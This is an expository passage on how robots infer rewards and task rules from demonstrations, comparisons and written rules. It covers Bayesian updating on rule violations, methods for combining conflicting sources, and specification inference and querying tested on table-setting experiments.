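
- Options. These are explicit when a person compares two recordings. They are implicit in a demonstration, because the person could have shown any other path.
- Grounding. This turns each option into robot behaviour, so that it has a reward. The instruction "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug.
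- Reliability, β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the chance of choosing anything but the best option approaches zero.

A learner can rule out standing still as the intended response to "Do not go into the water" by considering the other instructions the person could have given. Someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

A written reward is also evidence in this scheme. Designers usually test a reward in a few environments, so the learner assumes that it produces good behaviour there and remains uncertain about what they would want elsewhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which uses this assumption, people wrote a separate reward for each environment and a program inferred the common objective behind them. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments.

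The cup and the laptop show how the calculation works for a rule. Suppose that before seeing any demonstrations, the learner considers it nine times as likely that people want the rule followed as that they don't. If they do, a demonstration breaks it 10% of the time, by mistake. If they don't, half of all demonstrations break it, simply because the path is convenient. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if people want the rule / chance if they don't).

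One violation lowers the odds that people want the rule from 9 to 9 × 0.1/0.5 = 1.8, and a second lowers them to 0.36. The probability falls from 90% to 64% and then to 26%. A demonstration that obeys the rule multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so three of them more than offset one violation.

Jeon and colleagues' formula can produce these percentages. With two options and β = 1, a person breaks the rule 10% of the time if doing so reduces their reward by about 2.2 units, and 50% of the time if it doesn't affect their reward. With a very large β, a single violation would practically refute the rule, because the learner would assume that people never make mistakes.

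The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rates. Suppose people break a rule 40% of the time even when they want it followed, as might happen with a speed limit. Two violations then lower the odds only from 9 to 5.8.

### When two violations count as one

Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if the pieces are independent once the reward is known. If a demonstrator repeats the same motion out of habit, the second recording adds little or nothing, and the odds should stay near 1.8. A learner that treated ten such copies as independent would put the odds at about a million to one against the rule.

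If violations share a cause, a second one can even be evidence that people want the rule. Suppose most apparent mistakes come from a misaligned camera. After one violation, the chance of another might be 80% if people want the rule, because the camera probably caused the first, and 55% if they don't. A second violation would then raise the odds that people want the rule from 1.8 to about 2.6, though it would be better to check the camera.

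Rules and demonstrations can share errors too. If an engineer chose the 1 m limit by watching the recordings, the recordings are not independent evidence for it.

### Two confident sources that contradict each other

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what to do when at least one source is confidently wrong. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A learner that has not modelled the right explanation will misinterpret either her statement or her behaviour.

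Multiplying the probabilities can then give an absurd answer. Suppose Alice's words imply a 99% chance that she wants toast, 1% for pasta and one in a million for cake, while her past meals imply 99% for cake, 1% for pasta and one in a million for toast. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the product makes pasta 98% likely, although each source implies only a 1% chance of it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to fall back on a wider range of possible rewards. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cakes, and propose four criteria for a good range:

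- Mixed weights. If the sources disagree about several features, each may be right about some of them. The range should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- Intermediate trade-offs. The truth may lie between the sources, so the range should include compromises.
- Informativeness. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the range should too. If both lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it needn't ask about soap.
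- Balance. The behaviours favoured by the two sources should be about equally common in the range.

A choice of flights illustrates the compromises. Alice can pay $1 for a nine-hour flight, $2 for five hours, $6 for two or $9 for one. Her words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, which favours the $9 flight. Her past bookings imply about 11 cents an hour, which favours the $1 flight. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if it is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two original rewards would overlook the $2 and $6 flights.

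Mixed weights trade off against informativeness, because a learner that puts more trust in what the sources agree on has less protection if both are wrong.

### Mixing behaviours instead of rewards

The simplest way to combine two rewards is to add them, but this can produce behaviour that neither supports. In one small example from the paper, each reward alone leads the agent to a state with a certain feature, while their sum leads it to a state without the feature. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore mix the behaviours. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works as follows for a reward for cake and a reward for toast:

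1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. An agent pursuing the cake reward produces a share b of them, and an agent pursuing the toast reward produces the rest.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat these steps to collect a range of rewards.

An agent that follows any collected reward behaves, on average, like a mixture of the two original agents. If the true value of pursuing cake is 10 and that of pursuing toast is 4, the agent's average result is always between 4 and 10. So the agent does at least as well on average as it would by following the worse source. This guarantee is weak for a safety rule, because the worse source may be the one that doesn't reflect the rule.

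A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that pursue the rewards with mixed weights. The researchers compare the methods on their criteria:

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour on which the sources agree | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Only if they agree on all of it | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
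| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all the mixed rewards agree too | Yes |

They tested the methods in a simulated kitchen on a small grid. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any step. For each action, the planner calculates

value of the action − λ × average loss of future reward.

The loss is how much less the agent could earn after acting than if it had done nothing, averaged over the range of rewards. A larger λ makes the agent less likely to take actions that close off options.

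In one test, one source gave 3 points for cake and 0 for toast, the other gave 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. MIRD-IF left the flour unused, because combining the two zeros makes pasta the best dish. Whether MIRD-IF was right depends on how much one trusts the sources, and the researchers count each result as a success under a different criterion.

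When both sources favoured cake, the agent made one under almost every method. The exception was a method that treated each source as the truth plus random noise of a fixed size. It assigned about a 22% chance to cake being undesirable, so the agent avoided making one.

In the last test, one source gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. Adding the rewards always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at making dough and then stopping, but they sometimes did nothing. Given runs that ended in toast, inverse reinforcement learning occasionally inferred that dough itself was bad.

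The cautious choice of making dough helps only if someone then tells the agent which dish to make, and the experiments included no such person. They also used a tiny environment whose workings the agent knew completely. The method has to solve a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every reward it collects. The researchers suggest that a policy learned by imitation could replace one of the rewards, which would bring the method closer to combining a rule with demonstrations, but they did not try it.

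### A range of possible formulas

The rewards in the kitchen depend only on the present state, so they can't express a rule about order. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies the Bayesian approach to temporal logic instead. It builds formulas from three kinds of requirement: always maintain a condition, eventually complete a step, and complete one step before another. The method gives each formula a probability rather than selecting a single one.

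The calculation favours strict formulas that fit the data. If each of n requirements had a 50% chance of being met by accident, a behaviour would meet all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. A demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore supports it in proportion to 2ⁿ. If a demonstration also meets one extra requirement, it supports the formula that includes that requirement twice as strongly as the formula without it. The researchers set the penalty for a violation to cancel about four satisfying demonstrations.

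They tested this on setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, using 71 demonstrations from six people. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the true one, measured by the share of requirements they had in common. But under one set of starting assumptions, the most probable formula also wrongly required the fork to go down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, and if each canceled four that followed it, they would cancel just 16 of the other 67.

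The method assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but each person gave about 12 on average, so a few people's habits may have looked like a rule. The method also assumes that the tracking system always detects correctly whether a piece is in place, so it would attribute a sensor's error to the demonstrator.

A related mistake occurred with 24 simulated air-combat exercises. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The learned formula also required the attacking aircraft to release their weapons, because they often did so in successful missions.

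### Acting before the answer is known

A robot may have to act while several formulas are still plausible. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare four aims:

- Most likely: satisfy the most probable formula and ignore the others.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: satisfy formulas with the highest total probability.
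- Chance constrained: ignore the least probable formulas, up to a total probability δ, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

Suppose two compatible formulas have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, which conflicts with both, has a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, while minimum regret satisfies the third. Shah and colleagues recommend coverage when the formulas come from experts who disagree. That amounts to a vote on what the experts want, and it doesn't establish which of them is right.

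They tested the other aims on the dinner table, using beliefs learned from 30 demonstrations. There were 25 possible formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. A robot arm set the table 20 times under each aim, and a simulator did so 20,000 times:

| Aim | Formulas used | Correct on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
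| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the required orders, so relying on it led to violations in half of the simulated runs. Using three formulas almost eliminated the violations. The three did not include the true formula, but together they evidently covered the missing order.

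Caution did little harm in this task. The most cautious robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 permitted ways to order the eight pieces, but it still set the table. Caution would do much more harm if one plausible formula required an action that another prohibited.

### Asking about the doubtful case

A person can often resolve the robot's uncertainty about the task with one answer, if the robot asks the right question. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot chooses the performance of the task whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, carries it out, and has the person judge the result.

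Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plate must go down before the bowl and a 70% chance that only the bowl matters. Asking a person whether it is acceptable to place the plate and then the bowl would reveal nothing, because the answer is yes either way. Asking about placing the bowl alone, which has a 70% chance of being acceptable, would show which possibility is true.

In simulations with up to six questions, a learner that started with two demonstrations and then asked questions came closer to the true formula than one that received the same total number of examples, all of them demonstrations. The two were about equally confident, so the demonstration-only learner was more often confidently wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that identical demonstrations may have made it confident in rules that were too strict, which is the error of counting copies as independent evidence.

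They then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three questions each. The robot made no wrong table settings in the test runs that followed. The median similarity to the true formula was 0.83. When every piece had to be on the table, the most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 people. When some pieces were optional, it was right for two of six. The robot could therefore behave correctly without a perfect formula, though it might need one in a less familiar setting. The study had no comparison group that taught by demonstration alone.

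The robot can also choose what kind of help to request. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. When choosing, the robot can take into account how much of the person's time each kind of help requires.

The method of Shah and colleagues assumes that the person's judgement is always correct. Asking whether a path is acceptable also helps with only some causes of disagreement between the rule and the demonstrations. Showing someone the path that passed 0.9 m from the laptop can reveal whether it was a slip or a sensible exception, but it will reveal a sensor error only if the person notices it. If people want different things, the answer will depend on whom the robot asks.

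### Safety rules that people often break

Treating every rule as uncertain is troubling for safety, because enough violations will override any rule that starts with a probability below 1. Taking the stakes into account only delays this. Suppose breaking a rule that people want does 10 units of harm and obeying one they don't want does 1. Breaking the rule becomes the better choice once the odds that people want it fall below 0.1. In the laptop example, that takes three violations, or six if wrongly breaking the rule does 1,000 units of harm.

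The objection to treating a safety rule as uncertain evidence is that frequent violations should not weaken it at all, just as the clearance for cyclists should not depend on how closely drivers usually pass them. The people a rule protects may also have no part in the demonstrations.

One reply is to estimate more realistically how often people break a rule they support. If violations are equally common whether or not the rule is right, they don't change the odds that it is right. But the estimate may be wrong, and a small error repeated over thousands of recordings can still make the rule look wrong.

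A firmer reply is to fix some rules in advance. Jeon and colleagues accept that designers of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars may need to constrain what the system learns from its users. In Bayesian terms, the rule gets a probability of 1, which no evidence can change. The learner considers only objectives that respect the rule and uses the demonstrations to learn everything else. This works only if designers fix both the rule's thresholds and its place in any ranking.

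If a fixed rule is wrong, the learner can't correct it. A sensible approach is to fix rules against severe or irreversible harm, such as pouring hot coffee on someone, and leave rules about the distance from the laptop or the order of the cutlery open to revision. Repeated violations of a fixed rule should still prompt an engineer to check the sensors and definitions and consider whether the rule needs an exception. Someone responsible for the system would then decide whether to change it.
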